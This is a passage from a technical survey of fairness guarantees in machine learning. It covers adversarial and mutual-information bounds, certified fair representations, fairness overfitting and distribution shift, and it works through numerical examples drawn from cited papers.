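The two sides are equal only if the adversary predicts the true probability of each group at every z. Training the representation against an adversary therefore minimises a lower bound on the mutual information, but a guarantee requires an upper bound.

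The difference can be as large as possible. Suppose Z has two coordinates, each equally likely to be positive or negative, and people are in group A if their coordinates have the same sign and in group B otherwise. A linear adversary can do no better than chance, so its lower bound is zero. But an adversary that multiplies the coordinates can identify everyone's group, and a vendor who did the same could approve all of group A and nobody in group B.

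Song and colleagues state that if the adversary's predictions are within ℓ nats of the true group probabilities, measured by average Kullback-Leibler divergence, then I(Z; S) is at most the adversary's lower bound plus ℓ. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.10 between two equally sized groups, this total must be below 0.005 nats. The developer would therefore need an adversary within 0.005 nats of the true probabilities, and could not verify this without already knowing them.

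### The group reappears after scaling

Gupta and colleagues found that this weakness matters in practice. They tested MaxEnt-ARL and Adversarial Forgetting, two methods whose developers had reported removing nearly all information about sex from the Adult census data with negligible loss of accuracy. The developers' evidence was that a new classifier, trained on the finished representation, predicted sex poorly.

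A classifier with the same architecture as the original adversary, a small neural network with one hidden layer, could not predict sex when trained on the raw representation. After standard scaling, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, a newly trained classifier of the same kind predicted sex easily.

Standard scaling is reversible, so by the data-processing inequality it leaves I(Z; S) unchanged. The representation therefore already contained the information about the group, in a form that the adversary could not learn to extract. Many vendors apply standard scaling routinely, without thinking about fairness. Some of the representations led to larger parity gaps than a network trained on the original data with no fairness measure.

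A likely explanation is that training against the adversary shrank the difference between the groups without removing it. Both methods produce deterministic representations. If everyone in group A had a coordinate of 0.001 and everyone in group B had 0, a network would have trouble learning from the difference, but scaling the coordinate would make it as large as any other. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 on that coordinate, the same difference would carry only about 10⁻⁷ nats, and no amount of scaling would recover the group.

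To fix this, Gupta and colleagues built batch normalisation, which is similar to scaling, into the adversary, but it made little difference. They also found that some representations from *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, another adversarial method, produced small gaps with simple classifiers but large ones with neural networks or random forests.

### An upper bound from two estimates

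For a guarantee, Gupta and colleagues split the information about the group into two parts that they can bound. If the representation depends only on the input X and random noise, then

I(Z; S) = I(Z; X) − I(X; Z | S)

The first term is all the information Z carries about a person, and the second is the part that goes beyond the person's group. Subtracting a lower bound on the second from an upper bound on the first gives an upper bound on I(Z; S).

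For the first term, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate of Z and draws the coordinate from the Gaussian with those parameters. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of this distribution from a standard Gaussian, averaged over people, is at least I(Z; X). The divergence has the closed form ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − 2 ln σ), so computing it requires no adversary.

The second term requires a *contrastive estimate*. For each person in a batch, a learned function f scores how well that person's own representation fits their input, compared with the representations of everyone in the batch from the same group. With M such representations, including the person's own, the estimate is the average of

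ln [ e^f(z, x, s) / ((1/M) Σ_j e^f(z_j, x, s)) ]

If f can pick out each person's own representation, the estimate is high, and Z must contain information about individuals beyond their group. If f is badly trained, the estimate is too low, and the bound on I(Z; S) is looser but still valid. An imperfect adversary, by contrast, makes the representation appear safer than it is.

The contrastive estimate cannot exceed ln M, which is a problem for small groups. In a batch of 128, a 10% minority has about 13 members, so the estimate for that group is at most 2.6 nats. If Z contained 4 nats about individuals in the group, the average over everyone would be too low by at least 0.14 nats, far more than the 0.0018-nat limit for guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.10 with a 10% minority. Even for equal groups, two estimates of several nats each would have to agree to within 0.005 nats.

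An earlier alternative uses a decoder trained to reconstruct the input from Z and the group. This also gives a lower bound on I(X; Z | S), but unlike the contrastive estimate, the bound includes the entropy of the input within each group, which is constant during training and generally unknown. A developer can therefore minimise the bound but cannot calculate its value in nats.

### The multiplier of 2

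By default, Gupta and colleagues do not minimise the upper bound itself. They multiply the contrastive estimate by 2, because different multipliers for the two terms gave them better control over fairness and accuracy, and 2 worked best. If both estimates were exact, the quantity in training would be

I(Z; X) − 2 I(X; Z | S) = I(Z; S) − I(X; Z | S)

This expression is below I(Z; S) whenever Z reveals anything about individuals beyond their group. If Z contains 3 nats of information about each person, 0.1 of them about the group, the expression equals −2.8. An encoder could add one nat about the group and one nat about individuals beyond their group without changing the value. The default objective is therefore not an upper bound on I(Z; S), and a low value gives no guarantee about the size of the gap.

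The developer can still get the guarantee after training, because the original inequality holds for any encoder of this kind, however it was trained. To do this, the developer can fix the encoder, train a new scoring function f, and compute the expression on fresh batches with a multiplier of 1. Any multiplier between 0 and 1 also gives a valid but looser bound.

A multiplier of 0 gives the upper bound that Song and colleagues use. It treats all the information in Z as if it were about the group, including the information about individuals that the representation is supposed to keep. Gupta and colleagues call this bound "very loose", and relying on it alone limits how accurate any prediction from Z can be. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.10 between two groups of equal size would require Z to contain at most 0.005 nats of information about anything. The same inequality would then apply with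 the true label in place of the group. If half of all applicants would repay, no vendor could approve them at a rate more than 10 percentage points higher than the rate for those who would not. The best possible accuracy would be 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Song and colleagues recognise this conflict. They limit the loose bound and an adversarial estimate separately, and recommend the loose bound for users who value a true guarantee above an expressive representation. The adversarial estimate allows more expressive representations but gives a guarantee only if the adversary is optimal.

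### What a given λ guarantees

Can a developer choose λ in advance so that the penalty must end up small? Baharlouei and Razaviyayn use a short argument that gives such a value, provided training finds the best possible model. Compare that model with one that ignores the applicant and flips a fair coin. The coin-flipping model has no dependence on group, so its objective is just its loss, B. The best model's objective cannot be higher:

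L(θ) + λD ≤ B

Since log loss is never negative, it follows that

D ≤ B/λ

For a yes-or-no label, B is ln 2, or 0.693. With λ = 100, the chi-squared dependence is at most 0.0069, and for two equal groups the gap is at most √0.0069, or 0.083. The table gives the corresponding values when one group is smaller than the other.

| Minority share | Bound on the gap at λ = 100 | λ that guarantees a gap of at most 0.10 |
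|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.083 | 70 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 193 |
| 1% | 0.42 | 1,751 |

Halving the guaranteed gap requires making λ four times as large. Baharlouei and Razaviyayn give a more optimistic bound because they treat B/λ as a limit on the gap itself, leaving out the square root. The bound covers decisions made at random with the predicted probabilities, and applying a cut-off to those probabilities could still produce a wider gap.

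The developer can tighten the bound without training the penalised model by using L₀, the lowest loss possible without a penalty. The best model's loss is at least L₀, so D ≤ (B − L₀)/λ. If L₀ were 0.45, the bound on the gap at λ = 100 for equal groups would fall from 0.083 to 0.049.

### Why a stationary point is not enough

The convergence theorems guarantee only a stationary point, where the objective is nearly flat. The argument for B/λ compares the trained model with a coin-flipping model that may be very far away, and flatness at one point doesn't show how the two compare.

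Suppose a neural network has memorised its training labels, and every score is within a millionth of 0 or 1. In the data, 50% of group A and 30% of group B would repay, and group B makes up 10% of the total. The prediction error and its slope are almost zero. The penalty's slope is also almost zero, because the function that turns the network's output into a probability is nearly flat at both ends. The network is therefore close to stationary, but it has a gap of 0.20 and a chi-squared dependence of 0.0144. At λ = 100 its objective is about 1.44, twice that of the coin-flipping model, and the penalty is twice the limit of 0.0069.

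Baharlouei and Razaviyayn acknowledge that their guarantees hold only for global optima, which may be impossible to compute. A simpler model does not necessarily help, because the chi-squared penalty is not convex in the parameters even for logistic regression, where the prediction error is convex.

Still, D ≤ B/λ holds for any model whose objective is at most B, even if the model is not a global optimum or a stationary point. A developer could keep this guarantee throughout training by starting from a network whose last-layer weights are all zero, which gives everyone a score of 0.5, and using full-data steps small enough that the objective never rises. Steps on random batches can raise the objective, but the developer can compute it on the full data at the end and compare it with B. By then the penalty is also known, so B/λ is mainly useful for choosing λ before training.

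### Limiting the rates directly

A developer who wants a particular gap can put the limit on the selection rates instead of on a divergence. For each group, training would require

−γ ≤ a_s − q ≤ γ

which keeps the gap between any two groups to at most 2γ. The usual method gives each of the two limits a multiplier, raises the multiplier while the group is outside the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, once the group is inside. Song and colleagues adjust their multipliers in a similar way, but their limits are in nats.

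These limits need neither W nor A to avoid the bias in small batches. A group's expected selection rate is the sum of its members' predicted probabilities divided by its known size, so it is already linear in the records. A batch with nobody from group B adds nothing to the estimate of that group's rate, but other batches offset this on average. The estimate is still noisy for a small group, because each member carries a large weight.

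Small groups also get better protection. For a yes-or-no decision, λ times the total variation penalty equals

max over c of Σ c_s (a_s − q), with c_s between −λπ_s and λπ_s

This is the same as limiting the rates with γ = 0, except that each multiplier is capped at λ times the group's share. With λ = 10, the multiplier for a group with a 1% share cannot exceed 0.1, even if the group is far from parity. A direct limit on the rates has no such cap, so the multiplier keeps rising until the group's rate comes within the limit.

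The loss of accuracy from a limit on the rates is also easier to state. Gupta and colleagues use a linear programme to find the fewest decisions that a perfect predictor would have to change to meet a given limit on the gap. If 50% of group A and 30% of group B would repay, and group B makes up 10% of applicants, a limit of 0.10 requires at least one error per hundred applicants. The predictor can meet the limit with that many errors by approving some applicants from group B who would not repay, equal in number to a tenth of the group. A linear programme has no misleading stationary points, but this one chooses decisions for known labels. Training a neural network under the same limits is not a convex problem, and the multipliers may never converge. In one part of their work, Baharlouei and colleagues replace a limit on the divergence with a penalty because such constraints are hard to handle.

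The developer can detect a failure by counting the approvals in each group and checking whether the model meets the limit. But this count covers only one classifier, so a developer who releases a representation to vendors still needs an upper bound on the information in Z or on the total variation distance between the groups.

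## From the training sample to new people

A model can approve both groups at the same rate in its training data and at very different rates among new applicants. In an extreme case, a neural network could memorise its training records and approve half of each group there, but approve everyone from group A and nobody from group B among people it has not seen. Every penalty computed on the training data would be zero, but the demographic parity gap among new applicants would be 1.

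### Counting decisions on held-out data

The simplest check is to set some people aside before training, run the finished model on them and count the approvals in each group. For n people from a group, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% confidence interval for the true approval rate, which is the counted rate plus or minus √(ln 40 / (2n)). With 100 people this margin is about 0.14, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 738 people.

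For the gap between two groups with n_i and n_j held-out members, the margin is

√[(ln 40 / 2)(1/n_i + 1/n_j)]

If the lender holds out 900 applicants from group A and 100 from group B and finds approval rates of 50% and 30%, the gap is 0.20 ± 0.14. This margin has the same form as the mutual information bound, with I replaced by ln 40 divided by the size of the held-out sample. Sampling error on 1,000 people therefore allows as large a gap as a penalty of 0.0037 nats, and small groups loosen both bounds in the same way. A margin of 0.10 requires about 740 people if the groups are equal in size, 2,050 with a 10% minority and 18,600 with a 1% minority.

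The interval is valid for one model that the developer fixed before looking at the held-out data. If the developer compares 20 values of λ on the same people and keeps the one with the smallest gap, that gap is likely to be small partly by chance. For all 20 intervals to hold at once, the margin for 100 people must widen from 0.14 to 0.18. Equal opportunity compares only people with a positive label, which makes the sample smaller. If 10% of group B would repay, 100 held-out members include about ten such people, and the margin on their approval rate is 0.43.

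For a single fixed classifier, counting each group's decisions is enough to estimate the gap between groups, without a dependence measure. Counting also works for a score whose cut-off is still undecided, because by the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality the margin of 0.14 for 100 people holds at every cut-off at once. A dependence measure becomes useful for a guarantee when the later classifiers are unknown, for instance when vendors will build their own on a representation.

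### Fairness overfitting

Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied how much the gap between groups grows from training data to new data. On COMPAS, it grew for an unpenalised neural network and for networks with three different fairness penalties, especially when training data were scarce. With some penalties, it grew twice as much as without one. This is plausible because the gap in the training data is partly due to chance, and training with a penalty tends to cancel that part too.

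Their definition of overfitting also includes measurement noise, because it compares the training gap with the average gap the model would show on a fresh sample of the same size, rather than with its gap in the whole population. Two groups of 125 people, each with a true selection rate of 50%, would show an average gap of 0.05 by chance. A model with no gap in training or in the population would then appear to overfit by 0.05.

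Their first bound applies to the average growth over training samples. Leaving out a small correction to the group counts, it is

growth ≤ (1/π_i + 1/π_j) √(κ / 2n)

Here n is the number of training records, and κ is the mutual information between the trained model's parameters and the features and groups in those records. If a developer listed 22,000 candidate models before seeing any data and then picked one, κ would be at most ln 22,000, or about 10 nats. κ does not include the true labels because the parity gap does not depend on them.

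Zamani and colleagues prove nearly the same bound, with κ + ln 2 in place of κ. Their bound limits the average difference between the training gap and the population gap in either direction.

Both bounds are looser than necessary for small groups. They allow for every record to shift the gap by 1/n_i + 1/n_j, but changing the features of someone in group i shifts only that group's rate, by at most 1/n_i. If we hold the groups of the training records fixed and count each record's own effect, the same kind of argument gives

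growth ≤ √[(κ / 2n)(1/π_i + 1/π_j)]

This is the mutual information bound with κ/n in place of I. The table gives all three for 10,000 training records and κ = 10 nats.

| Minority share | Laakom and colleagues | Zamani and colleagues | With each record's own effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| 1% | 2.2 | 2.3 | 0.22 |

Ten nats is very little for a neural network. A network with 1,000 parameters of 16 bits each could hold up to 11,000 nats of information about its training data. At that value, even the last column would exceed 1 for equal groups. Laakom and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be vacuous for large models and hard to compute.

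For equalised odds, their bound limits how much the sum of the two gaps can grow from the training sample to new people, and it depends on the size of the smallest combination of group and label. With the same n and κ, the limit is 0.18 if each of the four combinations has 2,500 people. If the smallest has 100, the limit is 4.4, which is uninformative because the sum cannot exceed 2.

### A bound based on coin tosses

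To get computable bounds, Laakom and colleagues imagine drawing n pairs of people and tossing a coin for each pair to decide which person goes into the training data. The more that can be inferred about the tosses from the model's behaviour, the more the model can overfit. They then shrink the information term in steps, replacing the model's parameters with its predictions and later with its gaps. The final version uses the information between a single coin toss and a single number, which is the difference between two gaps.

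They compared this version of the bound with the overfitting measured on COMPAS and Adult, using 1,050 training runs for each point. They report that the bound followed the measured values closely and rose roughly in proportion to them.

However, the final version is false as a theorem. One coin carries at most ln 2 nats, so for equal groups the bound computed on the full sample can never exceed √(32 ln 2 / n), which is 0.047 for 10,000 records. This would have to hold for every training method, but one that memorises its records can produce a gap of 1 on them and zero on everyone else. The argument fails because the information term counts only one coin, while the other factor in the bound is small only if all n coins are tossed afresh. The version that uses predictions and all n coins avoids this error, but it places no limit on the gap for the memorising network. The experiments are evidence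 that the single-coin bound is a useful indicator for ordinary training, but they do not guarantee that it holds.

Laakom and colleagues also tried drawing half of every training batch from each group, because their bounds are smallest when the groups are the same size. The table gives the gap between the sexes on COMPAS test data. DiffDP penalises the difference in average predictions, and HSIC is the kernel measure described earlier.

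| Penalty | 250 records, usual batches | 250 records, balanced | 2,500 records, usual batches | 2,500 records, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDP | 0.056 | 0.042 | 0.026 | 0.003 |
| HSIC | 0.101 | 0.059 | 0.098 | 0.008 |
| Prejudice remover | 0.128 | 0.106 | 0.136 | 0.126 |

Balancing the batches narrowed the gaps in every case, and by a factor of about ten for two penalties with 2,500 records. But it probably did more than reduce overfitting. Overfitting should shrink with more data, yet with the usual batches the gaps for HSIC and the prejudice remover hardly changed between 250 and 2,500 records, so those gaps were probably already present in training. Balanced batches also make HSIC a stronger penalty, because its value depends heavily on group size, and this alone could explain much of the improvement.

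The gap of 0.003 probably describes average scores, or a model that gives almost everyone the same answer. If a model approved half of each group, the test set would need about 70,000 people for chance differences between the groups' approval rates to average as little as 0.003. COMPAS has several thousand.

### Transferring a mutual information budget

A second theorem by Zamani and colleagues covers the penalty itself. Suppose the mutual information between decision and group is I_train in the training data. For a yes-or-no decision and two groups, its average value in the population is at most

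I_train + η ln 3 + 3h(η), with η = 2√((κ + ln 2) / 2n)

Here η is an upper bound on the average total variation distance between the table of decisions and groups in the training sample and the same table in the population, and h(η) is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability η. The theorem applies when η is at most ½. Mutual information equals the entropy of the decision plus the entropy of the group minus the entropy of the pair. When the table changes by η, the entropies of the decision and the group can each change by at most h(η), and the entropy of the pair can change by at most h(η) + η ln 3.

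For 10,000 records and κ = 10, η is 0.046 and the added terms come to 0.61 nats. The mutual information for two equal groups cannot exceed 0.69 nats, so the theorem's bound is almost uninformative at this sample size. Even at κ = 0, when the training data had no influence on the model, the added terms come to 0.20 nats. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.10, the total must be below 0.005 nats, which would take more than 780 million records at κ = 10.

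The actual estimation error is far smaller than the proof's bound. If the decisions of a fixed model are independent of group, mutual information computed from 10,000 records is too high by about 0.00005 nats on average. The bound is larger because the proof adds up the largest possible changes in the three entropies, while near independence these changes almost cancel.

A developer can get a much tighter bound by converting the penalty to a gap first. For two equal groups, a training penalty of 0.005 nats limits the training gap to 0.10. Adding the 0.09 from the earlier table gives a limit of about 0.19 on the average population gap. The average population mutual information is then at most 0.19 × ln 2, or 0.13 nats, which is less than a quarter of the direct theorem's limit.

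These are averages over possible training samples, so an individual model can be much worse. An average gap of 0.19 could mean a 19% chance of a gap of 1 and no gap otherwise. Zamani and colleagues also show that κ accumulates over training. If each of 1,000 updates reveals 0.1 nats about the data, κ is 100 and the added gap for equal-sized groups is 0.28. The developer may choose the best checkpoint without adding to κ, but must count the information in anything that guided the training, such as group-level results on the same data.

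### High-confidence certificates for representations

A certificate for a representation Z has to cover classifiers that do not exist yet. Luo, Hoag and Thomas (2023) introduced FRG for this purpose in *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees*. The user chooses the largest acceptable gap ε and the acceptable probability of failure δ. FRG then splits the data, using one part to find a candidate representation and the other to test it.

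The test computes an upper confidence limit for a quantity that is at least I(Z; S) and compares it with the limit that Gupta and colleagues' theorem gives for ε. If the candidate fails, FRG returns "No Solution Found". It does not try another candidate on the same data, because with enough attempts an unfair representation would pass by chance.

The information limit was so strict that it made predictions worse, so Luo and colleagues also tried a looser one in their 2023 paper. For a target gap of 0.08 on Adult, they raised the limit to 0.32 nats. The corrected bound would require 0.0028 nats, and at 0.32 nats it allows a gap of up to 0.85. They acknowledge that loosening the limit gives up the formal guarantee. In their experiments the gap exceeded 0.08 in at most 10% of runs, but they used only ten training sets of each size, so this means at most one failure per size.

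By 2025, Luo and colleagues had replaced mutual information with an adversary that tries to predict the group from Z. They use the identity

Δ = |Cov(Ŷ, S)| / Var(S)

which holds for two groups and a yes-or-no decision, because the variance of S is the same factor π(1 − π) that links the covariance to the gap. For the lender, this gives 0.018 / 0.09 = 0.20. The classifier with the largest gap is therefore the one whose decisions have the largest covariance with the group, in either direction.

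The new test draws pairs of held-out people, one from each group, and compares the adversary's decisions for them. A t-test on these differences gives a confidence interval for the adversary's gap, and the representation passes if the whole interval lies between −ε and ε. Passing with a small ε requires a lot of data. With 1,000 pairs, δ = 0.1 and decisions that are positive about half the time, the interval extends 0.037 on either side of the measured gap, so a representation can pass at ε = 0.04 only if the measured gap is below about 0.003.

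For a single adversary, this is a held-out test of one classifier. It becomes a guarantee for every classifier on Z only if the adversary is optimal, meaning that no other classifier has a larger gap. Luo and colleagues state this assumption and approximate the optimal adversary by ordinary training. The confidence level 1 − δ covers sampling error, but not the risk that the adversary is too weak, as in the scaling experiments by Gupta and colleagues.

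Even an adversary with exact probabilities can miss the worst-case gap if it always predicts the more likely group. Suppose group A makes up 67% of people, and Z takes two equally common values. Group A makes up 55% of people with the first value and 79% of those with the second. The adversary would predict group A for everyone, so its predictions would show no gap between the groups. But a vendor that approved only people with the second value would approve 59% of group A and 32% of group B. To find this gap, the adversary has to compare its predicted probability of group A with the group's overall share, 67%, instead of with 50%.

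Luo and colleagues trained each method 20 times on Adult, California census records and a set of health records. With δ = 0.1, FRG exceeded the permitted gap in at most 10% of runs and returned a representation in at least 90%. Several competing methods met the limit on the validation data used to tune them but often exceeded it on the test data. The competitors that reliably stayed within the limit tended to predict less well than FRG.

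Twenty runs are too few to confirm a 10% failure rate. With no failures in 20 runs, the true rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, and with two failures it could be as high as 28%.

### Certificates from finite representations

One way to avoid the assumption about the adversary is to let Z take only a limited number of values. FARE, which Jovanović and colleagues introduced in 2023, certifies such representations.

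A direct calculation shows why a finite list helps. If Z has k possible values, a classifier can only choose which of them to approve, so there are 2^k different yes-or-no classifiers. A developer can count held-out people at each value and apply Hoeffding's inequality to all 2^k classifiers at once. With 95% confidence, the worst gap is then at most the largest observed gap plus

√[((k ln 2 + ln 20) / 2)(1/n_i + 1/n_j)]

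With 1,000 held-out people from each group, this margin is 0.10 for ten values and 0.27 for a hundred, but ten values can describe people only coarsely. The certificate needs no adversary and covers every future classifier, including randomized ones, since they are mixtures of the 2^k deterministic ones.

Luo and colleagues found that FARE also reliably kept the gap within the limit in their tests, but that its certificates were often several times larger than the target and its predictions were usually worse than FRG's. They suggest that the finite list of values restricts what the representation can express. The two methods' certificates are not quite comparable, because FRG's smaller number depends on the adversary being close to optimal.

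### When the new population differs

Everything so far assumes that new people come from the same population as the training data. If they don't, the penalty and the gap can change in different ways. Suppose group B grows from 10% to 50% of the lender's applicants, while the approval rates stay at 50% and 30%. The gap is still 0.20, but the chi-squared dependence rises from 0.0144 to 0.042. Conversely, a change in the features of a small group can create a large gap while barely changing the penalty.

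Baharlouei and colleagues extend f-FERM to such cases by penalising the largest divergence over a set of possible populations. Each cell of the table of decisions and groups may change by a limited amount, and so may each cell of the table that would hold if decisions and groups were independent.

For small shifts, they approximate this largest divergence using slopes. The printed approximation omits the original divergence and keeps only the size of its slopes with respect to the two tables. For chi-squared, these slopes are zero only at independence, so the penalty still favours parity.

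For the Kullback-Leibler divergence with f(t) = t ln t, the slopes are not zero at independence. Suppose 10% of a lender's applicants belong to a minority, and the lender approves 5% of all applicants. If shifts are measured by Euclidean distance and constant multipliers are left out, the penalty is 4.00 when the lender approves both groups at the same rate. It falls to 3.62 when the lender approves 5.3% of the majority and 2% of the minority, so training would favour a gap. Using f(t) = t ln t − t + 1, which defines the same divergence, removes the problem.

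For large shifts, an exact formula exists under certain conditions. The method raises every cell of the actual table by δ and lowers every cell of the independence table by δ, without requiring the cells to add up to 1. The result is an ordinary minimisation problem, but the smallest group limits how large δ can be. If a group makes up 1% of people and the selection rate is 50%, the group's cells in the independence table are 0.005, and any δ of at least 0.005 makes the Kullback-Leibler penalty infinite regardless of the model's predictions.

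In one experiment, Baharlouei and colleagues switched the recorded sex of up to 20% of the people in the Adult training data. At 80% test accuracy, both robust versions had smaller parity gaps than the competing methods, and the small-shift version did best. This tests robustness to wrong group labels more than to a new population. With two equal groups and 20% of labels switched at random, the recorded gap is 60% of the true one, so a recorded gap of 0.02 would mean a true gap of about 0.033.

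### Training in one state and testing in fifty

In a more natural test, Baharlouei and colleagues used US census records to train models that predict high incomes in California or Texas. They tuned each method to a fairness violation of 0.02 on the training data, then tested it in all 50 states. The large-shift version of f-FERM kept the violation lowest, but the small-shift version was more accurate.

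Baharlouei and Razaviyayn ran a similar test of Dr. FERMI, a robust version of the chi-squared penalty. They trained on data from California, with four groups defined by race and sex, and again set the training violation to 0.02, this time for equal opportunity. The table gives averages over the 50 states. L1, L2 and L∞ are three ways to measure the size of a shift, and CVaR is a variant that also protects accuracy against shifts.

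| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy, 50 states | Equal opportunity violation, 50 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and colleagues | 71.4% | 68.4% | 0.113 |
| FERMI | 73.8% | 70.2% | 0.051 |
| Dr. FERMI, L1 | 73.5% | 70.1% | 0.039 |
| Dr. FERMI, L2 | 73.1% | 69.7% | 0.035 |
| Dr. FERMI, L∞ | 73.6% | 69.9% | 0.036 |
| Dr. FERMI, L2 with CVaR | 73.8% | 70.3% | 0.043 |

Every method's average violation exceeded 0.02, ranging from 1.7 times that value for the L2 version to almost six times for the method of Mary and colleagues. Some of this increase may be noise. If a state has 20 high earners in its smallest group, a true positive rate of 70% has a standard error of 0.10, and taking the largest difference among four groups amplifies the effect of that noise. An average over states can also hide a few states with very large gaps.

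The robust penalties did better than FERMI, but probably not because they anticipate shifts. For a yes-or-no decision, each of the three adds an increasing function of the ordinary chi-squared dependence. Apart from constants, this function is 2ε√χ² for L1 and L∞ and 2ε√(1 + χ²) for L2, where ε is the size of the shift. Except at exact parity, any model that training could settle on with a robust penalty is one it could also settle on with the ordinary penalty and a larger λ. Since all the methods had the same training violation, the differences more likely come from how the optimiser reached its solution and how the researchers tuned it. The L1 and L∞ penalties are identical up to a constant, yet their results differ by 0.003.

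Baharlouei and Razaviyayn also give a theorem that, for any shift, some choice of λ and ε makes the parity gap in the new population as small as desired. A simple case contradicts it. Suppose 90% of urban applicants and 10% of rural applicants repay, and in the training state the two groups are equally likely to live in cities. There, the predictions of a model that uses only location are independent of group, so no choice of λ or ε would change the model. In another state, group A might live entirely in cities and group B entirely in the countryside. Their average scores would be 0.9 and 0.1, and with a cut-off of 0.5 the gap would be 1.

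The proof works only if ε is large enough to cover the shift and small enough to keep the worst-case penalty low, and there may be no such value. Any penalty computed only from the training table of decisions and groups cannot show that a feature will be related to group in another population.

In tests with two groups, models trained in Utah, which had the largest initial equal opportunity gap, were fairer in other states than models trained in Virginia, which had the smallest. This is probably because a penalty has little to correct when the training data show almost no gap. A developer who expects to use a model in other places could therefore include training data from some places where the gap is wide. The developer can also measure the parity gap in a new place fairly easily, because this requires only the model's decisions and each person's group, not the true labels.

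### Wasserstein audits

In *From Fragile to Certified*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) model a shift as a change in people's features. They audit a classifier by searching for the largest gap between groups in any population within a set Wasserstein distance of the observed one. Each person's group and true label stay fixed, and the classifier may not use the group directly.

If every person's features can move by at most δ, the worst case is easy to describe. Anyone in group A whom the lender refused but who is within δ of the decision boundary can cross it, and so can anyone in group B who is approved and within δ. The worst gap in group A's favour is therefore

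Δ + (share of A refused within δ) + (share of B approved within δ)

where Δ is the current gap in group A's favour. If the lender refuses 5% of group A and approves 4% of group B within that distance, its gap of 0.20 could grow to 0.29. Unlike a robust penalty on the table of decisions and groups, this audit depends on how close people are to the boundary. It would reveal the risk in the city example if δ were large enough to turn an urban applicant into a rural one.

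Ehyaei and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 people and found that the usual measurements of the gap between groups varied widely, both when they retrained the model on each sample and when they kept one model fixed. Sampling error alone would cause a lot of variation. With selection rates of 50%, 95% of measured gaps would fall within about 0.06 of the true gap if the two groups were the same size, and within about 0.10 if one group made up 10% of the sample. Ehyaei and colleagues also prove guarantees that link the worst gap around the observed sample to the one in the population.

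If the audit limits the average distance that people move, instead of the distance for each person, small groups are again the most exposed. The average weights each group by its share, so moving a small group adds little to it. If the limit on the average is 0.01 over all applicants, everyone in a 1% group could move by a distance of 1, which might be enough to turn every approval in that group into a refusal.

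## What experiments with these penalties have found

In published tests, adding a dependence penalty almost always narrows the demographic parity gap, usually by more than half. Accuracy tends to fall by a few percentage points on tabular data, but it can fall by more than ten on photographs. The experiments are much less clear about which penalty works best. Few report the penalty's final value, which a developer would need to compare the measured gap with a bound.

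### Five penalties on five data sets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness via Independence*, tested the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty against four others: the difference in average scores, MMD, HSIC and the prejudice remover. They used Adult, COMPAS, two tasks from US census surveys (predicting income and travel time) and CelebA, where the model predicts whether a face is labeled "attractive". Each data set had two protected attributes, tested separately, and each result is an average over ten runs. The table gives the results for sex on Adult and CelebA.

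| Penalty | Adult: accuracy | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | CelebA: accuracy | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 0.165 | 0.084 | 78.1% | 0.517 | 0.357 |
| Difference in averages | 82.4% | 0.013 | 0.202 | 62.4% | 0.005 | 0.048 |
| MMD | 81.9% | 0.025 | 0.175 | 62.5% | 0.014 | 0.059 |
| HSIC | 82.9% | 0.027 | 0.185 | 63.4% | 0.022 | 0.038 |
| Prejudice remover | 81.8% | 0.007 | 0.125 | 65.5% | 0.040 | 0.051 |
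| Cauchy-Schwarz | 83.3% | 0.024 | 0.023 | 65.1% | 0.010 | 0.015 |

All five penalties reduced the parity gap in all ten combinations of data set and attribute, by between 41% and 99%. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty gave the smallest parity gap in five combinations, the prejudice remover in four and the difference in averages in one.

About 75% of the people in the Adult data have low incomes, so a model that predicts a low income for everyone is right 75% of the time and has no gap. The unpenalised network is about 10 points more accurate than that. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty loses 2.3 of those points and the prejudice remover loses 3.8. Lowy and colleagues use a crude baseline that replaces a random share of the model's decisions with the majority answer. Cutting the gap from 0.165 to 0.024 this way would lower accuracy to about 77%, so the penalties do much better.

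On CelebA, every penalised model lost 11 to 16 points of accuracy. Liu and colleagues write that their penalty lowers accuracy by less than 3.1% on every dataset except COMPAS, but their results for CelebA show relative losses of 16% to 17%. The losses were high partly because the initial gap was large. If the gaps in the table are gaps in decisions, narrowing the CelebA gap from 0.517 to 0.010 means changing at least 21% of all decisions, because the smaller group makes up 42% of the photographs. On Adult, the same penalty had to change at least 5% of decisions.

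### The equal opportunity results

The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty's biggest advantage is in equal opportunity, where it had the smallest gap in nine of the ten combinations. For sex on Adult and on the census income task, the other four penalties all widened this gap compared with using no penalty. None of the five penalties uses the true labels in these tests, so the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty's definition does not explain its better results.

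Further measurements by Liu and colleagues make the advantage seem less certain. Among people in the Adult dataset who actually have high incomes, the average scores of men and women differed by 0.15 with the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty and by 0.11 with the penalty on average scores. The gap of 0.023 in the table is therefore probably for decisions at one cut-off, and it could be much wider at another.

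The parity figures are hard to interpret for a similar reason. For the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty on Adult, the lower selection rate averaged 97.75% of the higher one, while the parity gap was 0.024. Both figures could describe the same decisions only if the model selected nearly everyone, which is implausible on this data, so one of them may describe average scores rather than decisions.

### When a heavier penalty widened the gap

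When Liu and colleagues raised the weight on the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty from 0.0001 to 0.05 on the Adult dataset, the parity gap narrowed from 0.072 to 0.028. Doubling the weight to 0.1 widened the gap to 0.079 and lowered accuracy from 82.4% to 80.0%. The same reversal occurred at all seven strengths of a second regulariser, which keeps the network's parameters small, so it was probably not a fluke of one run. The results tables give the gaps but not the final values of the penalties, so they don't show whether the penalty rose or fell as the gap widened.

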